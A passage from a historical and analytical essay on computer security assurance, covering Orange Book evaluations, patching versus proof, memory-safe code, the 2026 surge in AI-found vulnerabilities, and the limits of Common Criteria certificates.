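The best evidence for the economic explanation is SCOMP, the first A1 system. C. Bonneau, whom Pottinger interviewed in 1993, said that it sold fewer than 30 copies and never broke even. When Honeywell decided to rework SCOMP for newer hardware, its marketing staff estimated that the market for an A1 system would be at most 5 percent larger than for a B3 one, so Honeywell did no more formal work and aimed for B3. On LOCK, formal work on the trusted computing base had added about 22 percent to the cost of the programme. SCOMP's added cost might have been lower because it already had formal specifications, but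 it would have had to be much lower for A1 to pay.

IBM seems to have reached a similar conclusion. In the mid-1980s it built a B2 version of Xenix, a form of Unix for personal computers. It then gave the system to Trusted Information Systems, a consulting company founded by Steve Walker, instead of continuing to sell it.

However, demand for secure systems depended partly on which products were available. MacKenzie and Pottinger describe a vicious circle in which the work of building and evaluating a secure system made it expensive and out of date by the time it reached customers. Customers then bought cheaper, newer systems, and low sales pushed up the price of each copy. SCOMP also needed specially written applications. It sold fewer than 30 copies, which shows that few customers wanted SCOMP as it was but is weaker evidence of what they would have paid for an ordinary system with the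 same assurance.

The small market also needs an explanation. If Anderson's panel was even roughly right that the lack of such systems cost the Air Force $100 million a year, the Air Force alone should have bought more than 30.

### A policy that few customers needed

One possible reason for the decline is that the Orange Book tied assurance to multilevel security. The classes with strong assurance were all above B1, and every class from B1 up required labels and mandatory access control. A bank that wanted a simple, thoroughly checked system without labels had no class to ask for. Faigin (2013), in *Musings on a Book of Orange*, calls this a failure of the criteria, since high assurance does not need multilevel security, although the reverse is true.

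Companies outside defense mostly had no clearances to enforce, and MacKenzie and Pottinger report that the A and B divisions were largely irrelevant to them. The Orange Book probably also made proofs harder by tying assurance to a fixed set of features, because a system needed all of a class's features to get credit for assurance. Overseas observers concluded that even design proofs were so difficult partly because the systems were complex. The European criteria rated features and assurance separately.

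Lipner says that by 1990 it was evident that commercial customers did not need mandatory controls and would not use them. This is a change of mind, since Lipner wrote a paper in 1982 on how companies might apply such controls.

Even military users found the rules awkward. Adept-50 raised the classification of a job's output and restricted it to people with access to every file that the user had opened in the session. Schaefer, who regularly travelled to the Pentagon to help the system's users there, recalls that the list of permitted readers soon shrank to one person, so users created files that none of their colleagues could open. Lipner also cites the Military Message Experiment as showing that a system based on the Bell-LaPadula model was almost unusable, which is too strong because its users tolerated the controls once the designers had relaxed them.

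There is little sign that customers without clearances wanted high assurance of any kind. According to MacKenzie and Pottinger, they wanted the features of Division C and were not much bothered by its low assurance. Faigin's summary is "people don't pay for invisible assurance". The Orange Book never offered a class with strong assurance and no labels, but if they are right, such a class would not have found many buyers either.

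### Slow evaluation

Schaefer, who was chief scientist of the National Computer Security Center, blames the way the center carried out evaluations. He says companies were willing to build trusted systems but gave up because they could not predict how long an evaluation would take or what it would cost.

Much of the delay came from arguments over wording. When evaluators asked the drafters what a term meant, the drafters often disagreed, even though they had worked together for years and thought they had written precisely. The Center therefore decided to treat each ruling on the meaning of the criteria like a precedent in case law. Each ruling went through rounds of proposal, comment and revision, which took weeks to years. Meanwhile, a company might have to choose between two designs, knowing that the wrong choice would be very expensive to undo. Evaluators could not give advice that a later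 ruling might contradict. The rulings also tended to add requirements, which Schaefer calls "criteria creep". Some companies cancelled products because the hardware had become obsolete during the wait.

The Center's records include many of these arguments. From 1985 to 2000, evaluators and manufacturers posted more than 2,500 entries to an online forum on the Center's Multics machine. They debated, for instance, whether a channel for passing messages between programs was a "named object" that needed access controls, and how to apply login rules to operators who could walk up to the machine. One entry from March 1988 defined "security relevant" as "anything which the evaluation community feels may be relevant to system security".

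Lipner, who dealt with the Center as a manufacturer, also complains about paperwork. The Orange Book asked for little design documentation at C2 and B1, but by the mid-1980s evaluators were demanding much more, saying they could not understand the products without it. Companies hired people to write documentation that their own developers did not use. One company had to isolate the trusted software on a computer used only for administration, even though no users or untrusted programs could reach that machine.

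The Center could also be strict about features. IBM's RACF, a security add-on for mainframes, had been the drafters' example of a C2 product, but in 1984 it received only C1. Lipner recalls that RACF did not ensure that new files were free of data from deleted ones, because IBM's engineers thought this would slow the system too much. Schaefer says the problem was that customers could switch off the log of users' actions. In both accounts, IBM was trying to protect performance.

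Schaefer's account is fairly credible because it criticises his own institution, although he still defends the seven classes that he helped to write. But many of the recorded disputes were about C2 and B1, and manufacturers still completed 60 evaluations at those levels. Digital cancelled its kernel while the Center was still analysing the design, so most of the time before then had gone into development. The kernel was already late and its hardware was ageing, so a five-year evaluation like Blacker's would have been ruinous. Slow evaluation therefore probably deterred some companies, but it is unlikely to be the only reason so few products reached the top classes.

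### From time-sharing to workstations

The military had asked for multilevel systems because computers were expensive and people had to share them. As computers became cheaper, an organisation could buy a separate set for each level of secrecy, and the need for multilevel systems became less pressing.

Anderson's panel had foreseen this. In a passage that Schaefer quotes, it predicted that computers would become almost free, so each user could have one, but that secure systems would still be needed because people would use common databases and pass data to one another. Both predictions were largely right, since military organisations came to keep separate networks for each security level and needed guards, such as the one made from LOCK, to connect them. Faigin wrote in 2013 that multilevel security survived mostly in such specialised devices.

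Lipner's reasons for cancelling the VAX kernel support this explanation, but putting a secure system on the right kind of machine was not enough. IBM's Xenix ran on personal computers, and IBM still gave the secure version away. GEMSOS, the A1 kernel from Gemini Computers, is a similar case, since Gemini sold it in a network processor. A better version of the explanation is that cheap computers reduced the need to keep several security levels on any one machine, whatever its size. This helps to explain why few customers needed the policy and why the Air Force's estimated $100 million a year did not turn into sales.

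### The government as customer and regulator

Many builders of secure systems thought the government, which was supposed to be their main customer, had let them down. Bonneau said that agencies published requests for proposals with strong security requirements and then waived them or watered them down. Schaefer recalls a procurement officer who refused to let the Air Force ask for a B2 system because only Multics could have met the requirement in time, which the officer considered anticompetitive. Many other contracts demanded A1 where B1 would have been enough, and at least one demanded A2, a class that the drafters had dropped. Manufacturers would have had difficulty estimating demand from such documents.

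Export controls are a clearer case of the government limiting the market. Digital's engineers described the State Department's rules as extremely onerous for operating systems rated B3 or A1, so a higher rating could mean fewer customers. The government restricted these exports because secure computers in other countries would make it harder for US agencies to gather intelligence. Export controls also covered formal verification tools.

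The government also turned its attention to the lower evaluation classes. In 1987 a national committee required agencies that processed national security information to use C2 systems, and the Center adopted the slogan "C2 by '92". Since most manufacturers had their standard products evaluated at C2, agencies could comply by buying what they would have bought anyway. Faigin credits the campaign with improving Windows NT, the ancestor of today's Windows, because Microsoft had to build in the C2 features. But MacKenzie and Pottinger note that, as of 1996, NT's C2 rating applied only to machines with no network connection and with floppy drives disabled. The campaign was also late, since the Center had completed only 30 evaluations at all levels by the end of 1992 and did not reach its peak of 17 a year until 1994.

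The C2 policy is hard to blame for the decline. Lipner thinks the Center adopted it partly because so few products had reached the higher classes. C2 evaluations fell from 60 percent of the total up to 1990 to 36 percent afterwards, while B1 evaluations rose from 4 to 24 percent. Repeat evaluations inflate the B1 figure, but manufacturers were evidently willing to go one step above what the policy required. Export controls can't fully explain the decline either, because the onerous rules that Digital's engineers complained about applied only from B3 up, and the B2 systems did badly too.

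It is harder to judge whether the waived requirements contributed to the decline. Agencies may have waived them because nobody sold a suitable product, or companies may not have built one because agencies kept waiving the requirements, and the evidence is consistent with either explanation.

The end of the Cold War brought cuts in defense budgets, which made expensive special systems harder to justify. But Honeywell cancelled Multics in 1986, and Digital was worried about the size of the market well before the Soviet Union collapsed.

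### The advocates' answer

In their 2002 retrospective on Multics, Schell and Karger disputed the view that customers had rejected high assurance. They argued that later systems had shown that security kernels could withstand skilled professional attackers, and that the major manufacturers had largely ignored the technology. Manufacturers said that customers would not pay for high assurance, but customers said that nobody had ever offered it to them in a mainstream product.

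Both men had an interest in this answer. Schell had co-founded Gemini Computers and directed the development of its A1 product, and was still running a company, Æsec, when Yost recorded *An Interview with Roger R. Schell* (2012). Karger had worked on the kernel that Digital cancelled. Lipner had the opposite interest, since a small market justifies his decision to cancel that kernel. He later created Microsoft's programme for making its software more secure, which relies on how developers work and does not require proofs or high ratings.

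Schell and Karger were close to right, at least about what customers could buy. SCOMP needed its own applications, Multics was expensive and ran on unusual hardware, and Digital's kernel, which would have run VMS and Unix programs, never went on sale. No customer could choose between highly assured and ordinary versions of a familiar system at similar prices.

The claim that the technology worked is harder to test. Evaluators and engineers found that the A1 systems met demanding requirements, which is evidence for the claim, but few people used these systems and there is little record of attacks on them. Schell warned in 1979 against treating a lack of reported break-ins as proof of security, and his warning applies to kernels too.

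Customers would probably not have accepted the technology even if someone had offered it. Schaefer says he could not persuade the Center's director or most of its office chiefs to use any commercial product on the Center's own list of evaluated products, including the Center's B2 Multics machine and even Windows NT at C2. They knew more about computer security than most customers, and their job was to promote these products. Schaefer thought users in general disliked trusted systems because the systems were unfriendly and the mandatory rules were confusing.

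### What the cases can decide

SCOMP carried on as a product after Honeywell stopped doing formal work on it. The original had an A1 rating but sold fewer than 30 copies, so passing evaluation did not bring buyers. Its successor, STOP, was still on sale from the defense company BAE Systems in 2014, when Lipner called it the only survivor. Some government customers evidently wanted a strongly protected multilevel system for special purposes enough to keep one product going for three decades, but apparently not enough to pay for more proofs.

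GEMSOS was backed by a small specialised company, had a role in networks, and passed an A1 evaluation. Some years later, Schaefer still wrote that essentially no commercially available systems in use had protection equal to that of GEMSOS or a B2 Multics. Neither Schaefer nor Lipner gives sales figures for GEMSOS, so it is a weaker test than SCOMP. Multics had a B2 rating, satisfied users and labels that every customer received, but Honeywell cancelled it nine months after it received the rating.

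Low demand best fits these cases, and cheap separate computers were a large part of the reason demand was low. Slow evaluation and export controls also hurt some products, but SCOMP sold badly even after a successful evaluation, and IBM was not interested in Secure Xenix even though it ran on personal computers and aimed only at B2.

There is also some evidence that customers disliked labels themselves. Lipner notes that Trusted Solaris and SELinux added mandatory controls to ordinary operating systems, at roughly the B1 level, but were not widely used outside a few national security applications. These were mainstream systems with current hardware and software, so outdated technology doesn't explain their limited use. SELinux has since spread to Android phones, where it confines apps and system services but does not separate levels of secrecy.

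No product offered the opposite combination, high assurance without labels, so it is impossible to tell how far customers were rejecting the military policy and how far they were indifferent to assurance. It is also impossible to tell whether they would have paid for assurance in a product otherwise as good as its rivals, because every system at B2 or above was late, expensive, awkward to use or short of software, and some were all of these. The same few systems are therefore evidence both for Lipner, who can point to their poor sales, and for Schell and Karger, who can point to their shortcomings.

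## Patching as the alternative to proof

Customers who didn't buy the highly rated systems still wanted their ordinary ones to resist attack, and manufacturers responded by fixing flaws as people reported them. Penetrate and patch is the strategy of finding flaws by attack and repairing each one, without showing that none remain. Anderson's panel had little faith in it in 1972, because attacks can't prove that a system is free of flaws. But it suited companies that wanted to ship features quickly, because they could sell a product first and pay to fix only the flaws that turned up. In the late 1990s, an industry emerged to search commercial products for flaws, and Lipner says it became evident that evaluated products fared no better under attack than others.

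### Two practices that differ from patching

Disciplined development addresses flaws before release, though people often lump it together with penetrate and patch. In January 2002, after worms had spread through Microsoft's products, Bill Gates told the company's staff to put security ahead of new features. Microsoft stopped most work on Windows for about two months to train developers and review code. In 2004 it made the Security Development Lifecycle, a set of steps that Lipner helped to create, compulsory for its main products. Designers list the ways an attacker might abuse a feature, and programmers avoid functions that often cause buffer overflows. Automated tools search the code for known kinds of mistake, testers feed programs malformed input, and security staff review the product before it ships. These steps do not amount to a proof, but they should leave fewer flaws to patch.

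Microsoft counted 62 bulletins about critical or important flaws in Windows 2000 in the first year after its release, and 24 in the same period after the release of Windows Server 2003, which had been through the 2002 review. The drop is some evidence that the review helped, but one bulletin can cover several flaws, and Server 2003 also shipped with some risky features switched off.

A memory-safe language, such as Java or Rust, removes a whole class of flaw by preventing a program from reading or writing outside the memory it is entitled to use. The compiler rejects code that might do so, or inserts a check that stops the program if it tries. Within this narrow scope the guarantee resembles a proof, because it covers every input, not only those a tester tried. Multics got part of this protection from its hardware and the language PL/I. Karger and Schell add that its stack, which holds the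 address each routine returns to, grew upward in memory, so an overflow ran into unused space instead of overwriting the return address an attacker would want to change.

Designers who sandbox a program assume it will have flaws and limit what an attacker gains from them. Chrome runs web page code in processes that have little access to the rest of the machine, so an attacker usually needs a second flaw to get out. Sandboxing is closer to a reference monitor than to patching, although the software that confines the process is usually a large, ordinary kernel.

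### When patching would be enough

Patching alone would keep a system secure if four things were true:

1. Flaws run out, or become so rare that looking for another isn't worth the cost.
2. Defenders find flaws before attackers do.
3. Users install the fixes in time.
4. An attacker who gets in before then can't do lasting harm.

Patching depends heavily on the first condition, because if flaws never became scarcer, defenders would have to keep fixing each new one before attackers exploited it.

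### Whether finding flaws uses them up

Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, asked whether all this repair was doing any measurable good. Suppose a researcher finds a flaw and the manufacturer publishes a fix. Attackers learn of the flaw from the announcement and break into machines whose owners haven't installed the fix, which does damage C_pub. If the researcher keeps quiet, that damage never happens unless somebody else finds the flaw. If an attacker finds it, the damage is C_pub plus C_priv, the harm the attacker does before anyone notices. With p as the chance that an attacker finds it, telling the manufacturer reduces the expected damage only if

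p (C_priv + C_pub) > C_pub.

If p, the chance that someone else will rediscover a flaw, is 10 percent, looking for flaws is worthwhile only if secret attacks do more than nine times as much damage as public ones. Rescorla thought that secret attacks were probably fewer. Looking for flaws therefore makes sense only if p is high, which requires a pool of flaws small enough for two people to find the same one.

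Rescorla tested whether the pool was shrinking by checking whether people found fewer flaws as software aged. The data were 1,391 flaws from a US government index as of May 2003. The rate of discovery did not reliably decline for any of four operating systems (Windows NT 4.0, Solaris 2.5.1, FreeBSD 4.0 and Red Hat Linux 7.0). When Rescorla grouped the flaws by the year they first appeared in a product, from 1997 to 2000, only the 1999 group showed a clear decline. The data could not rule out that people would keep finding flaws at a constant rate for years.

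That is weaker than showing that the rate was constant. The samples were small, with only 39 flaws for FreeBSD. Seven of the eight lines Rescorla fitted sloped downward, although the same flaws contributed to several of them. Rescorla also had to guess each flaw's age from the versions listed in the index, but argued that errors in these guesses would mostly exaggerate a decline.

In *Milk or Wine* (2006), Ozment and Schechter answered Rescorla with better data on one system, OpenBSD, a version of Unix whose developers had long put security first. Ozment and Schechter used the source code's history to date when each flaw was introduced and repaired. Over seven and a half years and fifteen versions, they counted 140 flaws, 87 of which were already in the first version they studied. The developers repaired 58 of those 87 in the first four years and the other 29 in the remaining three and a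 half, a fall from about 14 a year to about 8. Ozment and Schechter called the statistical evidence of a decline strong.

The decline was also slow. The median lifetime of these old flaws was at least 2.6 years, which gave attackers a long time to find them. *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting* (Ozment, 2005) had predicted a faster decline, but the paper now carries a note advising readers to use the later analysis. The 2006 study could not measure how hard people were looking for flaws, so part of the decline might reflect waning interest. It also counted some bundles of fixes as one flaw, which may have made the decline look steeper.

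In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues extended the OpenBSD data to 22 years and added nine years of data on the Firefox browser. Both became less vulnerable over time, but current developers did not necessarily write more secure code than their predecessors. So patching seems to remove flaws, over many years, from code that is otherwise left unchanged, while new code keeps introducing more.

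### Memory-safe code in Android

Google's work on its Android phone software suggests a way to slow that inflow. Around 2019 it began writing much of Android's new code in memory-safe languages, chiefly Rust, Java and Kotlin, and left most of the old C and C++ in place. It recorded 223 memory-safety flaws in 2019 and 85 in 2022. Their share of all Android flaws fell from 76 percent in 2019 to 24 percent in 2024, and below 20 percent in 2025. According to Google, most such flaws are in recent code because people gradually find the ones in old code, so changing only the new code has a large effect.

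In 2025 Google reported about five million lines of Rust in Android and a single memory-safety flaw in them, which its engineers caught before release. The flaw was in code marked "unsafe", where Rust allows operations that the compiler can't check. Google put the rate of memory-safety flaws in its Rust at less than a thousandth of the rate in its C and C++ code. The gap may narrow as people spend longer examining the Rust. Google also used other defenses over the same period, but a drop this large in a system on billions of phones is the best evidence that removing a class of flaw works at scale.

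Memory safety does not prevent other classes of flaw. In November, Anthropic (2026) listed 91 publicly catalogued flaws that its AI searches had found in open-source software. Roughly two thirds were memory errors. The rest included a way to log in as an administrator of a chat server without a password, which a memory-safe program could allow just as easily.

### Finding and fixing in time

The other three conditions failed together in the WannaCry attack of May 2017. The NSA, whose Center had run the Orange Book evaluations, had found a flaw in Windows file sharing and kept it for its own use, reportedly for more than five years. Microsoft released a fix in March 2017. In April a group called the Shadow Brokers published the NSA's attack program, and in May WannaCry used it to encrypt the files on some 200,000 computers whose owners had not installed the fix in the two months it had been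 available. Many of the computers were in British hospitals.

Delays like this are normal. Moody's, the credit-rating agency, reported in October 2026 that flaws under attack typically take three months to patch. Companies often test a fix before installing it, since it can break other software. But a published fix helps attackers, who can compare the old and new versions of a program to see what changed.

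A patch closes the hole an attacker used, but it doesn't recover stolen documents or remove a trap door the attacker left behind. Karger and Schell doubted that intrusion-detection software would help much against professionals, who could rehearse on a duplicate machine, as the Air Force team had done. The real attack would then produce one isolated anomaly, and the intruder could erase the record of it before anyone reacted.

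### The surge of 2026

In 2026 AI models made flaws much easier to find. The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list, a public catalogue of known flaws, had gained 93,450 entries by 9 November, nearly twice the total for all of 2025, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026).

Microsoft had been fixing around 100 flaws a month. In October it fixed more than 1,400, more than in all of 2020, its previous record year (Krebs, 2026, *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws*). The company credited language models with finding so many. In November it fixed another 1,093, taking the year's total past 5,100 (Krebs, 2026, *Microsoft Fixes Nearly 1,100 Security Vulnerabilities*).

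Attackers seem to use very few of these flaws. By November the US government had added 217 entries that year to its list of flaws known to be under attack, compared with some 95,000 new CVE numbers. That is about 0.2 percent, and some of the 217 may be older flaws. The list is a good guide to what users should fix first, but it includes only attacks that somebody noticed, so it is less useful for judging what skilled spies are doing.

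The clearest figures on repair come from Project Glasswing, in which the AI company Anthropic has, since April 2026, given selected organisations access to its Mythos models to search for flaws. Anthropic also searches open-source software itself, reports flaws to the volunteers and companies who maintain it, and publishes running totals. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), a post to a security mailing list, quotes the May figures.

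| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Projects that had received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws reported | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Reported flaws with a released fix | 97 | 629 |
| Share with a fix | 6% | 12% |
| Reported flaws without a fix | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reported a lower count from VulnCheck, which found that the project's ledger marked only 217 flaws as fixed and another 4,866 as reported to maintainers. The government's list also grew by 217, but this is a coincidence. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, explained that 629 is the number of flaws for which maintainers have released a fix, while 217 is the number with the status "fixed" in the ledger. Cornelißen also pointed out that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, and that the ledger leaves out flaws that partners such as Microsoft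 fix in their own products. Between May and November, even by the higher count, Anthropic reported between six and seven flaws for every one that maintainers fixed.

### Emptying the pool, or lengthening the queue

An optimist can read the surge in reported flaws as a sign that the number left to find is finally falling. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reported in March that an Anthropic model had found 22 flaws in Firefox in two weeks. Mozilla, which makes the browser, rated 14 of them high-severity, almost a fifth of the number of high-severity Firefox flaws fixed in 2025. Mozilla later found 271 flaws with Mythos, according to SecurityWeek.

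Rescorla's model of a finite pool predicts such a surge. If a program has N flaws and people find each one at a rate b, they find flaws at a rate of N·b·e^(−bt) at time t. With 1,000 flaws and a b of 0.1 per year, they find about 95 in the first year. If better tools raise b to 1, they find about 632 in the first year and 233 in the second. But an almost unlimited pool would produce the same first-year surge, and only a later fall in discoveries would distinguish the two. Firefox discoveries had not fallen by November, when one release fixed almost 100 flaws.

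The other reading is that repair has become the bottleneck. Anthropic says that people can't check, report and fix flaws as fast as its models find them. Of its nearly 38,000 candidate flaws, outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 by November and confirmed 94 percent as real. But Anthropic sent maintainers 3,225 reports without this outside review. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the download tool curl, assessed 34 of Anthropic's reports and found that 19 weren't vulnerabilities and six were minor. Assessing such reports takes time that maintainers could spend on repairs.

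Both readings can be true of different software. Microsoft, which pays its own engineers, went from issuing about 100 fixes a month to over 1,000, and its customers now have to test and install them all. Many open-source projects have no such staff, and the queue is growing there.

Leaving the queue alone has become riskier, because others can now find the same flaws. By November, 1,654 of the 7,349 entries in Anthropic's ledger were duplicates, which VulnCheck takes as a sign that other people had found and fixed them first. Some may be flaws that Anthropic's own models found twice. If only half were independent finds, someone else found about 11 percent of the entries within a year, and Rescorla's p would rise well above that over the years that flaws tend to survive.

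AI could shorten the queue by writing the fixes too, but the evidence on that is mixed. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet had two leading mid-2026 models repair six serious, complicated flaws under a range of conditions. The models rarely closed every route to the flaw without also changing how the program behaved, and some of their patches passed the tests but left the underlying cause in place. Six hard cases can't show how models do on routine ones, and Microsoft's thousands of fixes suggest that a company with enough engineers to check the work can go much faster.

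## Common Criteria certificates for commercial operating systems

Governments continued to certify commercial products while manufacturers came to rely on patching them. The Orange Book's evaluators had accepted only American companies' products, so other countries set up their own schemes, and a company that sold in both the United States and Europe had to have its products evaluated twice. In 1999 the Common Criteria replaced both the Orange Book and the European criteria. By 2006, 22 countries had agreed to recognise each other's certificates at the lower levels, according to *Information Assurance* (2006), a report by GAO, the US Congress's auditors.

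### Separate ratings for features and assurance

Unlike the Orange Book, the Common Criteria rate a product's features and its assurance separately. The vendor first writes a security target, which lists the security functions it claims for its product and the conditions under which the claims hold. It can write its own list or adopt a protection profile, a standard set of requirements for one kind of product, such as firewalls or operating systems. It then chooses one of seven Evaluation Assurance Levels, which set how thoroughly a laboratory will check the claims.

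The company hires a commercial laboratory that the government has accredited. A national body reviews the laboratory's work and issues the certificate. In the United States, that body is the National Information Assurance Partnership (NIAP), which the NSA runs.

| Level | Official name | Rough Orange Book equivalent | Products on a 2007 list |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAL1 | Functionally tested | None | 5 |
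| EAL2 | Structurally tested | C1 | 90 |
| EAL3 | Methodically tested and checked | C2 | 33 |
| EAL4 | Methodically designed, tested and reviewed | B1 | 53 |
| EAL5 | Semiformally designed and tested | B2 | 3 |
| EAL6 | Semiformally verified design and tested | B3 | 0 |
| EAL7 | Formally verified design and tested | A1 | 2 |

The equivalents apply only to assurance, since a product at any level can have any set of features. The product counts come from Route Fifty's *Under attack* (2007). A simple product without labels could now be evaluated at the highest level, which the Orange Book had not allowed, but 181 of the 186 listed products were at EAL4 or below. Countries recognised each other's certificates only up to EAL4, which gave companies another reason to stop there. Even EAL7, the highest level, required a proof about the design but not the code, as A1 had.

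### Windows NT at C2

Windows NT's earlier rating had depended heavily on its conditions. NT 3.5 earned a C2 rating in 1995, but as of 1996 NT's rating held only for stand-alone machines with the floppy drive disabled. The drive had to be disabled because anyone who started the computer from a floppy disk would be running a different operating system, which could read NT's files without checking permissions.

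Microsoft supplied a tool that checked whether a machine met the C2 conditions. A reader commenting on Schneier on Security's *Microsoft Windows Receives EAL 4+ Certification* (2005) recalled that the tool also failed machines with a second operating system installed. Most organisations bought NT to run on a network, so the earlier rating did not apply to how they used it. NT 4.0 received a C2 rating that covered networked machines in November 1999, about three months before Microsoft released its successor, Windows 2000.

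### Reading the Windows 2000 certificate

In October 2002 Microsoft announced that Windows 2000 had received a Common Criteria certificate at EAL4, and the company publicised the result heavily, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *Windows and Common Criteria* (2003). *SoK* (Patel, 2026), a former evaluator's survey of how evaluations go wrong, interprets such a certificate to mean that an accredited laboratory examined one version of a product, in one configuration, against the requirements in its security target, and that a national body reviewed the work.

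Most of the requirements for Windows 2000's certificate came from the Controlled Access Protection Profile, which was based on class C2. The profile assumed a "non-hostile and well-managed user community". TaoSecurity's *Thoughts on Recent Microsoft Common Criteria News* (2005) points out that the profile covered networks only if every machine was under the same management and constraints.

| Part of the certificate | What it covered | What it left out |
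|---|---|---|
| Version | Windows 2000 with Service Pack 3 and one further patch | Every later patch |
| Features | Roughly those of class C2, with some additions | Labels and mandatory access control |
| Users | Well-managed people who might make casual or accidental attempts to break the rules | Determined, well-funded attackers, and malicious developers or administrators |
| Network | Machines under a single management | The internet |
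| Level | EAL4, which tests resistance to attackers of low ability | Skilled attackers |

Based on the profile, Shapiro's *Understanding the Windows EAL4 Evaluation* advised users not to connect the machine to the internet, not to run email, and not to install software unless they completely trusted its developer. It called the certificate a rigorous government confirmation that Windows security was inadequate. Shapiro was developing a rival research system, EROS, but conceded that Microsoft had used the most complete profile available for operating systems and that commercial versions of Unix were no better.

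Some readers thought this unfair. In the mailing-list discussion *Windows 2000 declared secure*, Hughes (2002) pointed out that the profile also described itself as suitable for a "moderate" level of risk. Shapiro replied that the word was unfortunate, and blamed a tendency in the Common Criteria community to exaggerate what each level meant. The blog post *On Shapiro's Understanding the Windows EAL4 Evaluation* (2004) argued that nobody had claimed the profile was enough for a machine on the internet, and advised buyers to read the security target instead of comparing levels. It also noted that a profile with mandatory controls existed, but that Windows could not have met it.

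The two sides largely agreed about what the certificate covered but disagreed about whether it was reasonable to expect buyers to read it so carefully. Shapiro had the better argument, because a certificate is supposed to help people who can't judge a product's security themselves, and Microsoft's publicity gave them an assurance level without listing the assumptions behind it.

### The vendor pays the laboratory

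The company that wants the certificate chooses the laboratory and negotiates the price. Ross Anderson (not the James Anderson who wrote the 1972 Air Force report) and Shailendra Fuloria of Cambridge University argued in 2009 that this could turn certification into "security theatre". As Patel summarises the argument, buyers can't tell a strict evaluation from a lax one, so a laboratory gains little by being strict and may lose customers.

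Ross Anderson, Steven Murdoch and Mike Bond later cited a payment terminal that had passed evaluation. An attacker could defeat it with a paperclip, by making a hole in the casing and tapping a data line inside. The people who relied on the terminal were not allowed to see the certification report.

Shapiro told Route Fifty in 2007 that companies were going to a second laboratory when the first would not give them what they wanted. He said this was "not hypothetical" but named no case. Alan Paller of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, said that some laboratories abroad were making a fortune because they were easier than American ones, but he named no case either.

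The defenders reply that outsiders check the laboratories. In the United States a government programme reviewed each laboratory's competence every year, and NIAP staff followed each evaluation and reviewed the results. But GAO found that NIAP had lost about ten of its reviewers in fiscal year 2005, that replacements took one to two years to train, and that 142 products were in evaluation by February 2006.

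The laboratories have an obvious incentive to be lenient, but there is little public evidence of how often they act on it. Most of their tests and results are confidential, so outsiders cannot repeat an evaluation to check whether a laboratory was too lenient.

### Paperwork and code

Many critics complained that evaluators judged documents rather than code. Wesley Higaki, who ran product certification at the security company Symantec, said in 2007 that "we're just going through the motions". Shapiro compared EAL4 to an audit in which the accountant checks that the paperwork is complete but never checks the numbers, and wrote that evaluators inspected essentially none of the code.

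That last claim was wrong, or at least too strong. The 2004 blog post quotes the official evaluation method, which requires an EAL4 evaluator to examine a sample of the code. The sample should include complex parts of the design, and the evaluator should examine more code if the sample raises concerns. The evaluator also repeats some of the developer's tests, runs independent ones and looks for vulnerabilities.

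There is also some evidence that evaluations improved products. NIAP officials told GAO that evaluators found software flaws in nearly every product, and that an evaluation led to two or three fixes on average. Six of the seven companies GAO visited said evaluation had improved how they developed software.

Two or three fixes on average is few compared with the 62 bulletins about serious flaws that Microsoft issued for Windows 2000 in its first year. The average covers all kinds of products, many much smaller than Windows, so an operating system may have received more fixes. But a company could remove a flawed feature from the evaluation instead of repairing it, and many of the flaws that one laboratory reported were in the documentation.

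GAO concluded that nobody had measured whether the programme worked. The laboratories had records of the flaws they found, but NIAP had not collected these records because of confidentiality agreements with the manufacturers. GAO recommended that NIAP consider publishing summary figures, and the Department of Defense agreed.

### A patch ends the certified version

A certificate covers only the exact version the laboratory examined, so a version with a flaw repaired is no longer certified. In July 2003 Microsoft released a patch for a serious flaw in Windows 2000, and in August the Blaster worm used that flaw to spread across the internet. Customers who installed the patch were no longer running the certified version, but without the patch they were open to the worm unless a firewall blocked it.

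Ten of the 18 agencies that told GAO about buying evaluated products said the versions on the official list were out of date.

The defenders answer that a company can have a minor change approved without a full evaluation. Patel objects that attackers move much faster than the certification bodies that approve the changes. In *sec-certs*, Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues (2023) looked at 25 such updates for products with flaws that became public after certification. One update, issued three years after certification, fixed three flaws that were already known before the product was certified. According to several others, a flaw was outside the part of the product that the laboratory had examined, but the reasons appeared only in a confidential report.

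### Certified products and known flaws

Lipner's harshest criticism was that certified products did no better under attack than others. Janovsky and colleagues wrote software to compare some 5,400 Common Criteria certificates with the US government's database of known flaws, matching products by name, manufacturer and version. They checked the matches for 100 certificates by hand and found that 89 percent were correct.

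About 7 percent of certified products, 362 in all, had known flaws. But the software could match only 684 certificates to any product in the flaw database, and more than half of those had a known flaw. That share is probably too high for certified products in general, because a product is more likely to be in the database if someone has reported a flaw in it. The 7 percent figure is too low, because many flaws never reach the database.

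About 59 percent of the flaws became public after certification. The rest were already public, although the manufacturer may have fixed some of them in the certified version or left the affected part out of the evaluation. The most common kinds of flaw, such as buffer overflows and unchecked input, were similar to those in open-source software.

Janovsky and colleagues also tested whether products at higher assurance levels had fewer or less severe flaws. They used a rank correlation, which is 0 if two things are unrelated and −1 if one always falls as the other rises. The correlation between assurance level and number of flaws was −0.02, which is practically nothing. The correlation with average severity was −0.28. They call a correlation of that size strong, but it accounts for only about 8 percent of the variation in the rankings. Evaluation may not even be the cause, since companies may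 choose higher levels for simpler products or ones they have built more carefully.

The study can't settle Lipner's claim because it has no comparison group of similar uncertified products. Its results do make it unlikely that a higher level meant noticeably fewer known flaws.

### ROCA and EUCLEAK

Makers of the chips in bank cards, passports and identity cards seek much higher assurance levels than operating system companies do, and the laboratories that evaluate these chips test for attacks by skilled people with special equipment. Janovsky and colleagues left smart cards out of their correlations because the industry rarely reports flaws to the public database. The statistics are therefore least informative about the most thoroughly evaluated products, and the evidence about those products comes from individual cases.

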